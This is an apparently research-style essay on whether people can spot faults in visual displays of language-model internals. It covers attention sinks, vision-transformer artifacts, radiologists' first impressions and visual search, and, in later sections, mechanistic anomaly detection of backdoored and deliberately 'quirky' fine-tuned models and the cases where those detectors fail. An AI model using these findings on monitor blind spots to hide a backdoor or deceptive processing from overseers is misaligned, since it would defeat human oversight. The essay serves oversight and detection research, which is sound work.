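Sun and colleagues plotted such grids for LLaMA2-7B, averaged over all the attention heads in a layer. They used the raw scores, before the model converts them into shares of attention. From the third layer on, just after the massive activations appear, attention was concentrated on the two tokens that carry them. The scores of these tokens were only slightly above zero, while many of the others were negative. The conversion magnifies the gap, because it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that 100 ordinary tokens each score −5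 and one sink scores 1. The sink then gets

e¹ / (e¹ + 100·e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.80

or 80 percent of the attention. Whether a sink stands out therefore depends partly on whether the designer plots the scores or the shares.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which made sinks well known, relied on measured performance as well as on what the attention looked like. Its method was meant to let models handle very long texts while keeping only part of the text in memory. Keeping the first four tokens restored performance, but keeping only one or two did not fully restore it. Pictures helped later, when the grids in Sun and colleagues showed that LLaMA2-7B attends heavily to a second token as well as the first, whereas earlier work had emphasised the start of the text.

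Like massive activations, attention sinks are ordinary features of working models, and the two need not occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing a model's design or training can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. LLaMA2-7B collapsed when researchers zeroed its massive activations because it had learned to depend on them, which a model trained differently never has to do. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also finds that sinks push some attention heads towards nearby words. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes another explanation for sinks, which is that they absorb attention a head doesn't need.

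### Artifacts in vision transformers

The best example of people seeing something wrong comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and treat each one as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta. It did well on many tasks but surprisingly badly with LOST, a program that finds objects in images using a model's internal maps. The maps of DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had neatly followed the objects, but DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots in plain areas of background.

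Darcet and colleagues state that simple visual inspection was enough to show the artifacts. They then found that the odd patches could be separated from the rest by their norm, the overall size of a patch's activations. Most patches had norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37 percent were above 150, and the typical odd patch had a norm about ten times the usual. The norms formed two separate clusters, so the team could choose the cutoff of 150 by hand.

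The spots in the maps also led Darcet and colleagues to look for a cause. The spots lay where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, so the model could discard its contents and lose little information. The team trained simple classifiers on single patches and found that the high-norm ones held less information about their own position and pixels, but more about the image as a whole. They concluded that the model was reusing redundant patches as scratch space. When they gave it extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. On one standard collection of photographs, DINOv2's score for finding objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

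This example supports the case for spotting anomalies at a glance. People saw an oddity that no existing rule described, and its position on the map suggested a cause. But poor performance had prompted them to look, and they had clean maps from DINO for comparison. They then found similar spots in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, two other families of vision transformer. Obvious spots don't always harm performance, since adding registers to OpenCLIP removed its high-norm patches but slightly lowered its object-finding score, from 38.8 to 37.1.

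The meaning of the spots is also open to dispute. Sun and colleagues found that registers learn values that don't depend on the image, and argue that they act as constants instead of gathering information about the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm patches to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations, which has the effect of registers without retraining. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares models by treating the top 2 percent of norms in each one as outliers. That rule is easy to apply across models, but it always finds outliers, even when a person looking at a model's maps could see that they are clean.

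### First impressions in radiology

A person might also sense that a whole picture is wrong without noticing any particular part of it. Displays that turn activations into images or video would depend on this ability, which radiologists often say they have. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed viewers chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each, and the viewers correctly classified 70 percent of them as normal or abnormal.

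Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested 49 breast specialists in four experiments. In the first, 14 radiologists saw pairs of mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, for half a second each. They clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated how abnormal the case looked. The researchers measured accuracy as

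d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of abnormal cases that a radiologist judged abnormal, F is the share of normal cases judged abnormal, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The radiologists averaged 1.14, which corresponds to getting about 72 percent of cases right if they make both kinds of error equally often. With normal viewing time, expert radiologists reach 2.5 to 3.0, or about 89 to 93 percent.

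Half a second allows perhaps two fixations, so this experiment doesn't meet the 250-millisecond test. *Finding cancer in mammograms* summarises earlier work in which Evans used shorter exposures. Radiologists scored a d′ of about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and up to about 1 after two seconds, so most of what they could get from a first impression was available within 250 milliseconds.

The radiologists could not locate the abnormalities. In the first experiment, 21 percent of their clicks landed on the abnormality, compared with 18 percent expected by chance. Their clicks were no more accurate when they were more confident in their ratings. They seem to have responded to something spread across the breast. They still scored 0.59 when shown only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They did about as well as usual when the images contained only fine detail (d′ of 0.97),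 but much worse with only coarse shapes (d′ of 0.26).

In the last experiment, Evans and colleagues cut out patches covering about an eighth of a breast. Tumour-free patches from women with cancer gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. If a whole breast amounts to eight independent patches, d′ should grow by a factor of the square root of eight, to between 0.9 and 1.1, which is close to what the radiologists achieved with whole images. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) extended the finding to older scans that doctors had reported as normal, from women later diagnosed with cancer.

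These results suggest that an expert could detect a diffuse change in a display of model internals, even if no single mark reveals it. They don't support the claim that reviewers can spot extreme values, because Evans and colleagues deliberately left out the obvious cancers, seeing little interest in showing that people can detect a bright white spot in under a second.

### How far the comparison with radiology holds

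The radiologists in each of the four experiments averaged 15 to 20 years of practice and had read an average of more than 7,000 cases in the previous year. People without training do no better than chance, and according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, giving them unlimited time doesn't help. Reviewers of model internals would start out much like these untrained viewers.

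Reviewers may not need decades to improve. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical background trained briefly on images of tissue and could then detect abnormal images at above-chance levels after seeing them for half a second. Part of their skill was related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like. Reviewers would likewise need to train on many displays already known to be normal or abnormal, including plenty of normal ones. Researchers could produce the abnormal ones by planting faults in models.

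The displays would also have to stay comparable from one model to the next. Mammograms show much the same anatomy in every patient, but the units of a network come in an arbitrary order, and separate training runs put different things in the same place. A texture that a reviewer has learned to recognise in one model's heat maps may mean nothing in its successor's. Activation-to-image displays might avoid this problem if they translated every model's activations into the same kinds of picture, though the translation could introduce oddities of its own.

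Even experts' first impressions are unreliable. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports a test in which 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, each time after a half-second look. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between radiologists was only 0.31. When each radiologist's two sets of ratings were compared, only 13 radiologists reached 0.6, the minimum standard for reliability, and none reached 0.75, the threshold for good reliability.

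False alarms would be a serious problem if faults are rare. Half the cases in the first experiment were abnormal, but in real screening only about 30 women in 10,000 (0.3 percent) have cancer. A radiologist who relied on a half-second glimpse, with a d′ of 1.14 and equal rates of misses and false alarms, would flag about 21 of those 30, along with some 2,800 healthy women. If faults in AI models were similarly rare, a reviewer who shut a model down after such a glimpse would nearly always be wrong. The reviewer also couldn't quickly check whether the alarm was justified, because the first impression doesn't include the anomaly's location.

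Evans and colleagues suggest using the overall signal as extra evidence alongside the marks that detection software already places on mammograms, rather than diagnosing cancer from a glimpse. Software may be able to supply that signal too. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements of a whole mammogram can predict how abnormal radiologists will find it at first sight. This would be even easier with model internals, since the activations are already numbers before anyone turns them into a picture.

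## The case that real anomalies demand slow search

Massive activations and the bright spots in DINOv2 were easy to see because each was a large value in one place. The case for slow search is that most faults won't look like this. A model spreads each model feature over many units, so a fault will usually appear as an odd combination of individually ordinary activations. If a display gives each unit its own mark, the reviewer has to combine the marks, which people do slowly.

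### How a model spreads concepts over units

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent four concepts. It can give each concept its own pattern of activations:

A = (1, 1),  B = (1, −1),  C = (−1, 1),  D = (−1, −1)

The first unit outputs 1 for both A and B, and the second outputs 1 for both A and C. A reviewer who looked at only one unit couldn't tell which concept was present, but could by looking at both. If A and D are present at once, however, their patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the layer loses both. The arrangement therefore works well only when few concepts are present at a time.

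This is a small example of superposition, which researchers can check for directly only in small networks where they know the right answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of such tests. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 units on a task with 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the inputs were sharing units. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when they removed an extra mixing of the inputs from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared-error penalty, it handled half the inputs and ignored the others. When they penalised large errors more heavily, by using the fourth power of the error, each input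 used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. Networks can therefore learn to share units, but whether they do depends on the training.

The evidence from large language models is less direct. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives the usual argument. Researchers extracted millions of interpretable model features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but the model's lists of activations have orders of magnitude fewer entries, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular and must overlap. The weak point is the number of features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable model features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common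 tests.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues linked superposition to the shrinking of language models' errors as the models get wider. They measured only the final layer, which turns activations into a choice of token, but a reviewer would mostly look at earlier layers. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models in their November 2026 survey.

Units can also respond to unrelated concepts in a network that has enough units to give each concept its own, for example if it represents concepts as perpendicular directions that don't line up with its units. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Whatever the cause, a reviewer needs several units to identify one concept. The problem may be smaller for units inside MLP sublayers, which Barez and colleagues describe as easier to interpret, citing work from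 2025 and 2026.

A sparse autoencoder can undo much of the mixing. If it works, a concept spread over hundreds of units gets a single entry, which a display can show as one mark. The argument for slow search then depends on whether one entry is enough to reveal an anomaly.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts are spread across several features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers found ten features for this count, each active over a range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths gave the position more exactly.

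They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variation. Replacing the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model would break the line, which shows that the model uses the curve.

A reviewer who saw only the first of these model features couldn't tell a count of 37 from one of 53. A reviewer who checked the features one at a time could also miss an anomaly. If a feature for short lines and one for long lines were active on the same token, each would look normal on its own page, even though no line is both short and long.

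Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The days lie around a ring, and moving the activations gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changed the model's predictions gradually too. Sparse autoencoders tended to break these shapes into many overlapping pieces, some of which duplicated each other. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects one piece alone may find no meaning in it or misinterpret it.

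Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpreting so many pieces a "complexity tax". They could avoid some of it by describing the whole curve at once, but only because they already knew that the model had to be counting characters. A reviewer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which curve to draw.

Some concepts may still be simpler than these shapes. Barez and colleagues conclude that treating each concept as a single direction is a useful approximation in some settings, and probes and steering both succeed by relying on it. An anomaly in a concept that fits this approximation could be a single extreme value.

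### A joint anomaly worked through

Suppose two activations are each standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across ordinary inputs their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. On one prompt, the first is 1.5 and the second is −1.5.

Neither value is unusual. If the activations follow a bell curve, each is at least this far from its average on about 13 percent of inputs. On a heat map of the 3,584 activations in Gemma-2-9b's list for one token, about 480 cells would be at least as strongly coloured. But the two activations almost never differ by this much. The standard way to measure how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance, is

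D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of activations, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is a table of how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together. In words, D is the distance from the average, measured against how much the activations normally vary in that direction. For two standardised activations with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

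Putting in the values gives

D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

so D is about 6.7. The same number comes from looking at the gap between the activations. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap has a standard deviation of only about 0.45, and on this prompt the gap is 3, or 6.7 standard deviations.

The next table compares this prompt with two others that have the same first activation. The odds in the last column are only illustrative, because they are based on a two-dimensional bell curve, which real activations often don't follow.

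| First activation | Second activation | Mahalanobis distance | Inputs at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 31 percent |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.4 | 1 in 370 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.7 | 1 in 6 billion |

In the middle row, the second activation is exactly average, so a heat map would show it in the most neutral colour on the scale. The pair is still rare, and a reviewer looking for strong colours would pass over the cell that makes it unusual.

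To find such a pair by eye, a reviewer would have to know which activations normally agree. Gemma's 3,584 activations form 6.4 million pairs, and an anomaly may involve more than two activations.

A single model feature can't cover every version of this anomaly either, for a reason Ameisen and colleagues describe in their analysis of how Haiku adds numbers. A model feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The sums for the two anomalous pairs, (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), have the same total as the sums for the two ordinary pairs, (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). A model feature that is active for both anomalous pairs must therefore be active for at least one ordinary pair too. Catching both anomalous pairs without false alarms takes at least two model features.

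The Mahalanobis distance can also miss anomalies. It suits activations that form an oval cloud, but the days of the week in Llama lie around a ring. The average of the seven days is near the middle of the ring, where none of the days is. An activation there would be strange, but its distance would be close to zero, so the formula would rank it as more ordinary than any of the days.

The practical importance of combinations is harder to establish. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of model features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active entries of a sparse autoencoder, removed different subsets of them and measured how the language model's behaviour changed. They then tried to predict the effects of subsets they hadn't used for fitting. Adding up individual effects ranked these subsets in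 nearly the true order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including the effects of pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

Pairs mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined model features to steer a model on difficult exam questions, where the rank correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. On ordinary prompts, a reviewer who considers features one by one may therefore miss little about their effects. But the experiment doesn't test how often a rare combination signals a fault, because the effects of two features can simply add together even if the features almost never occur together.

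None of this work reports a real fault that was visible only in a combination. The claim that most faults take this form is inferred from how models represent concepts. Some striking anomalies, such as the massive activations, do not take this form.

### Combinations in the model and conjunctions on the screen

A reviewer may not need a conjunction search to find an anomalous combination of values inside the model. That depends on whether the designer draws the combination like the green T, as a single mark with an odd combination of visual features. Here are three ways to draw the pair (1.5, −1.5).

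| Display | What the anomaly looks like | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map with one cell for each activation | A fairly red cell and a fairly blue cell, among many like them | Compare cells with each other |
| One dot for each token, with the first activation as hue and the second as size | A small red dot among large red dots and small blue dots | Search for a conjunction |
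| One dot for each token, with the two activations as its horizontal and vertical position | A dot far away from a narrow diagonal band | Probably notice it at once |

The heat map is arguably the worst of the three, because neither cell is odd on its own and the reviewer has to discover a relationship between them. The search for a green T was easier in this respect, since people could recognise the target as soon as they attended to it. The scatter plot is the best, but somebody has to choose which two activations to plot, and plotting every pair in Gemma's list would take 6.4 million plots.

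Conversely, a single odd number in the model can appear on the screen as a conjunction. Suppose a CircuitKIT diagram uses colour for a node's type and size for its attribution score, and has 150 large attention-head nodes, 149 small MLP-sublayer nodes and one large MLP-sublayer node. The reviewer has to search for the large MLP node by its combination of colour and size.

Inside the model, however, only the sublayer's score is unusual. It is too high for an MLP sublayer, and the model's design fixes the sublayer's type. If the display sized each node by how its score compares with the usual score for its type, the sublayer's node would be the only large one and should pop out. Hiding the attention heads would have a similar effect. Both changes alter the display but leave the model and the anomaly the same.

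This weakens the argument from superposition. That argument shows that a picture of individual units is a poor place to look for many anomalies, but not that every picture is. To choose a better picture, though, the designer needs to know in advance which activations to plot together or which nodes to compare.

### How long it takes to scan 300 nodes

Pruned attribution graphs often have hundreds of nodes. The search times that Treisman and Gelade measured give a rough idea of how long a person would take to scan one with 300. Each straight line they fitted has a slope and a starting value, which covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of items, such as pressing the key. For the green T, the starting value was 398 milliseconds, so the estimate is

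398 + 28.7 × 300 ≈ 9,000 milliseconds

or 9 seconds. The other estimates in the table come from the same calculation.

| Search | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Single visual feature | 1.4 s | 8.0 s |
| Conjunction, green T | 9.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Conjunction, distinct colours and shapes | 6.6 s | 12.3 s |
| Conjunction, similar colours and shapes | 17.0 s | 28.2 s |

These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest cards had 30 letters in the first experiment and 36 in the second, and people saw isolated letters instead of nodes joined by lines. The estimate of 1.4 seconds is especially uncertain, because search times for a single visual feature didn't rise in a straight line when the target was present. A diagram of 300 nodes would also need more eye movements than a small card. But search may be faster than estimated if people can use colour or shape to skip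 many items in a conjunction search, a possibility that *A computational model of serial and parallel processing in visual search* (2023) traces to work from 1989.

Accuracy is also a concern, since people in the hardest of these searches missed a fifth of the targets among only 36 letters. A reviewer who scanned 300 nodes in 17 or 28 seconds might well miss more.

If most of the graphs a reviewer inspects are normal, search times for absent targets matter most. A conjunction search takes about two and a half times as long as a search for a single visual feature when the target is absent, and more than six times as long when it is present. Pop-out therefore shortens a routine check by a smaller proportion than it shortens the search for a real fault, because people still tend to look over a display before deciding that nothing is wrong.

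### How long it takes to understand them

All of these times are short compared with the time that people spend on attribution graphs. A Neuronpedia podcast gives a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to analyse a single prompt. Anthropic reported something similar in 2025, when it wrote that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words. In a graph of 300 nodes, two hours comes to

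7,200 seconds / 300 nodes = 24 seconds per node

The average of 24 seconds per node is about 350 times the 67 milliseconds that each extra letter added when people had to decide that there was no green T. But a person may dismiss one node immediately and spend several minutes on another, and the two hours include working out how the nodes fit together.

Most of the work comes after a person has found a node. To label it, they study the nodes connected to it and the page for its model feature. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with software-generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group related nodes automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

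The researchers' graph for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, an invented body, shows why grouping features takes judgement. Three model features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it mattered only that the word starts with D, so the researchers treated the three as one. The differences between them might have mattered on another prompt.

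The graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport retains a model feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. A reviewer could easily mistake that node for a fault. Whatever the node's colour or size, deciding that it was harmless required knowing that one feature can respond to unrelated things and judging which of them was relevant here.

After interpreting the nodes, the researchers tested their account by changing the activations of some groups and checking whether the others responded as the graph predicted. A reviewer who suspected a fault would need to run a similar test before acting on it, because the graph describes a replacement model that may work differently from the original.

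The two-hour figure is for explaining how a model reached an answer, which is not quite the same as checking for faults. A reviewer might finish much sooner with a good record of what normal graphs look like, but might take longer without one, since they would have to understand what the model was doing before they could call any part of it odd.

Real anomalies may well demand slow work, but scanning is a very small part of it. Even the slowest search in the table takes less than half a minute, or about 0.4 percent of two hours. Making the odd node pop out would save the reviewer no more time than that, unless it also let them skip reading the other 299 nodes.

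## The case for computing the anomaly first and showing it in one colour

A joint anomaly that is invisible on a heat map might become obvious if software first calculated how rare the combination of activations was. Suppose a display has one cell for each token, coloured by that token's Mahalanobis distance. The token with the mismatched activations, 1.5 and −1.5, scores 6.7, while ordinary tokens score far less. The reviewer then has to find a red mark among blue ones, which is a feature search.

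The red mark shows the reviewer where to start investigating, but it doesn't show which activations were odd.

### Choosing the colour scale

Any such score needs a colour scale, and scales that suit software may not suit people. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives two ways to convert a distance to a number between 0 and 1. One sets the 5th percentile of the training distances to 0 and the 95th to 1. About one ordinary input in twenty would then be as red as possible, so a display of 300 ordinary inputs would have about 15 fully red marks. The other method applies an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the standardised distance z. A distance three standard deviations above average becomes 0.95 and one six above becomes 0.998. A person probably couldn't tell the two resulting shades of red apart, though a program can easily distinguish the numbers.

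*Exploring Visual Prominence of Multi-Channel Highlighting in Visualizations* measured how much brighter a dot must be for people to notice it. Eight people looked at scatter plots of 150 grey dots and decided whether one dot was brighter than all the others. On a brightness scale from 0 to 100, they missed 34 percent of targets that were 10 steps brighter than the next brightest dot, but only 3 percent at 20 steps and 2 percent at 30. The range of brightness among the other dots hardly mattered. A designer should therefore leave a clear gap between the colour of the highest ordinary score and that of an anomaly.

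Even a single-channel search took much longer than a glance in these plots. Correct answers took 3.6 seconds on average when there was a brighter dot and 5.5 seconds when there wasn't. Every plot had 150 dots, so the experiment can't show whether more dots would have increased the time.

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues split the same total emphasis between brightness and sharpness. People missed 18 percent of these targets, compared with 9 percent for brightness alone and 4.6 percent for sharpness alone. This favours showing the score in one strong visual channel rather than two weaker ones.

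### Three ways to get the number

A probe turns all the activations in the list into one number. It can respond to a combination of individually ordinary activations if the combination lies along the direction it learned. But it must first be trained on labelled examples of the fault. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on the activations of a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers, among other things. With enough examples, the probes did better than asking the model whether a passage belonged in the category.

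A sparse autoencoder provides ready-made features, and a designer can colour each token by the activation of one of them. One feature may not be enough, however. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder had about 512,000 features, and their classifiers generally worked best when they combined about 1,000 of them. For harassment, ten were nearly as good when there was plenty of training data. Combining features this way produces a probe again, and in two of four tests it handled unfamiliar kinds of text less well than an ordinary probe did.

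A distance from normal activations needs no examples of faults, only examples of normal behaviour. That makes it the natural choice for an unknown fault, but a distance over a whole list of activations can drown out a small joint anomaly. If n activations follow a bell curve, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² has

average = n,  standard deviation = √(2n)

For the 3,584 activations in Gemma-2-9b's list, D² averages 3,584 with a standard deviation of about 85. If the other activations are unrelated to the odd pair, the pair contributes 45 to the total instead of the usual 2. This raises D² by 43, or half a standard deviation. About 30 percent of ordinary tokens would still score higher, so the token that scored 6.7 when only two activations counted would no longer look red.

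Distance therefore works best when a fault shifts many activations at once, or when the designer knows which few activations to include. Experiments are needed to determine whether real faults shift many activations.

### Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

The idea of flagging unusual internal processing without first explaining it goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict that they will show the diamond because it will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a supervisor would have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

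Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea with planted faults. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and by an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors used activations from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as their baseline for normal behaviour. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with other names.

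The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomalous case higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, the radiologists' d′ of 1.14 after half a second corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, if their impressions follow a bell curve.

With the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, the average was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, but results differed widely between tasks. The next table gives the average and the best result for seven of the ten tasks.

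| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
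| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Problems with the model or the data explain some of the failures. Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little to detect. In the science set, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", which would make any detector trained on the easy ones unreliable. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. In *MAD research update 2*, the research group EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, called Llama "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

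Changing the detector rarely helped. Features from a sparse autoencoder gave almost the same scores on Llama as raw activations (0.73 to 0.74), and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers. The autoencoder came from the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for whatever the extra training added. Detection depended mostly on the distance between the average activations for the two groups of names, which EleutherAI found was smaller in Llama than in Mistral.

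Leaving out part of the activations didn't solve the problem either. In earlier tests on Mistral, EleutherAI measured the distance only along the directions in which normal activations vary most, and the average AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.80. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most telling anomalies lie in directions where normal activations barely vary, which may explain the drop. It also finds that the best layers for detecting them differ between model families, so a display of a single layer could easily miss them.

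A better anomaly score may come from a model's errors instead of its activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its errors change on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the new input in the usual way, its errors on that input should rise and fall with its errors on the trusted ones, so a low correlation signals an anomaly. They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are planted faults that a trigger in the input sets off. In one test, the trigger was a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the new method scored 0.98.

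The new method needs many more calculations for each input, but its output is still one number. If these results hold for faults that nobody planted, a failure like Llama's would be a problem with a particular score, so a designer could keep the display and replace the score.

### Subtracting the original model

Sometimes the best baseline is another model. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning that they train it further on a smaller set of examples. Someone who has both versions can run the same text through each and subtract the activations:

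δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Everything the two versions share cancels out, which would include the massive activations if fine-tuning did not change them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues that the difference that remains is the signal of interest in a search for backdoors.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. They averaged δ at the middle layer of each model over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages still revealed what the fine-tuning was about.

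The researchers found these traces by converting the differences into text, not by looking at a plot. One method inserted δ into the model's activations on a special prompt and recorded which tokens became likely. For one cake model, the top token was "Culinary". The other method added δ while the model was writing. With δ added, a model trained to love cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 read these results, asked the models up to five questions, and identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. Without the results, the agent succeeded in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 questions.

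A coloured mark would have been less useful here. The length of δ is a single number and would be easy to show in colour, but it would only show that fine-tuning had changed the model, which a reviewer would already know. The information about cakes or cats is in the direction of δ, which words can express better than colour. Later work also uses language. For example, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) decodes δ by its estimated effect on the model's output, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) produces whole sentences.

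The traces may also be unusually strong in narrowly fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent usually failed. A reviewer also may not need the internals to find out about narrow fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared only the scores that the two versions gave to possible next tokens, and the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely were enough to indicate the purpose of the fine-tuning.

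### Two probes in one colour

The forum proposal for fast oversight would show two probe scores at once, as the hue and saturation of each word. *Visual Perception of Structured Symbols* (Hamill, 1984) describes these as integral dimensions, which people can't perceive individually, so a reviewer would struggle to read either score. But if Treisman and Gelade were right about integral pairs, an odd combination of scores could pop out as an odd colour.

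Some evidence suggests that mixed colours can pop out. D'Zmura (1991), in *Color in Visual Search*, found that the visual system has detectors for intermediate hues such as orange as well as for the basic ones, and that fast search relies on a single detector of this kind. An odd colour should therefore pop out if one detector responds to it and to none of the other colours on screen, which depends on where the odd colour lies among the normal ones.

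Suppose a word's hue runs from blue for a low deception score to yellow for a high one, and its colour goes from pale to vivid as a second probe's score rises. Blue and yellow lie on opposite sides of grey, so the possible colours form a line from −1 (vivid blue) through 0 (grey) to 1 (vivid yellow). If the two scores normally agree, ordinary words are either pale blue (both scores low) or vivid yellow (both high).

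| Deception score | Second score | Colour | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Pale blue (normal) | −0.3 |
| High | High | Vivid yellow (normal) | 1 |
| Low | High | Vivid blue (anomaly) | −1 |
| High | Low | Pale yellow (anomaly) | 0.3 |

Vivid blue lies beyond all the normal colours, so it should be easy to find. Pale yellow lies between them, like the medium ellipse among small and large ones, so the reviewer would probably have to search for it. In this example, the word with the high deception score is the harder one to find. If its second score fell to zero, the word would turn grey and its colour would no longer show the deception score, because grey has no hue. These predictions are based on simple displays.

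Giving each probe its own patch of colour is unlikely to help. In *Limitations on the parallel guidance of visual search*, Wolfe, Yu and colleagues (1990) found that people have much more trouble finding an item defined by two colours, such as a red-green item among red-blue and green-blue ones, than one defined by a colour and an orientation or shape. Their explanation is that people can direct attention to a colour and a shape at the same time, but not to two colours independently. Each item's two colours were side by side, so the result doesn't directly apply to the hue and saturation of a single patch.

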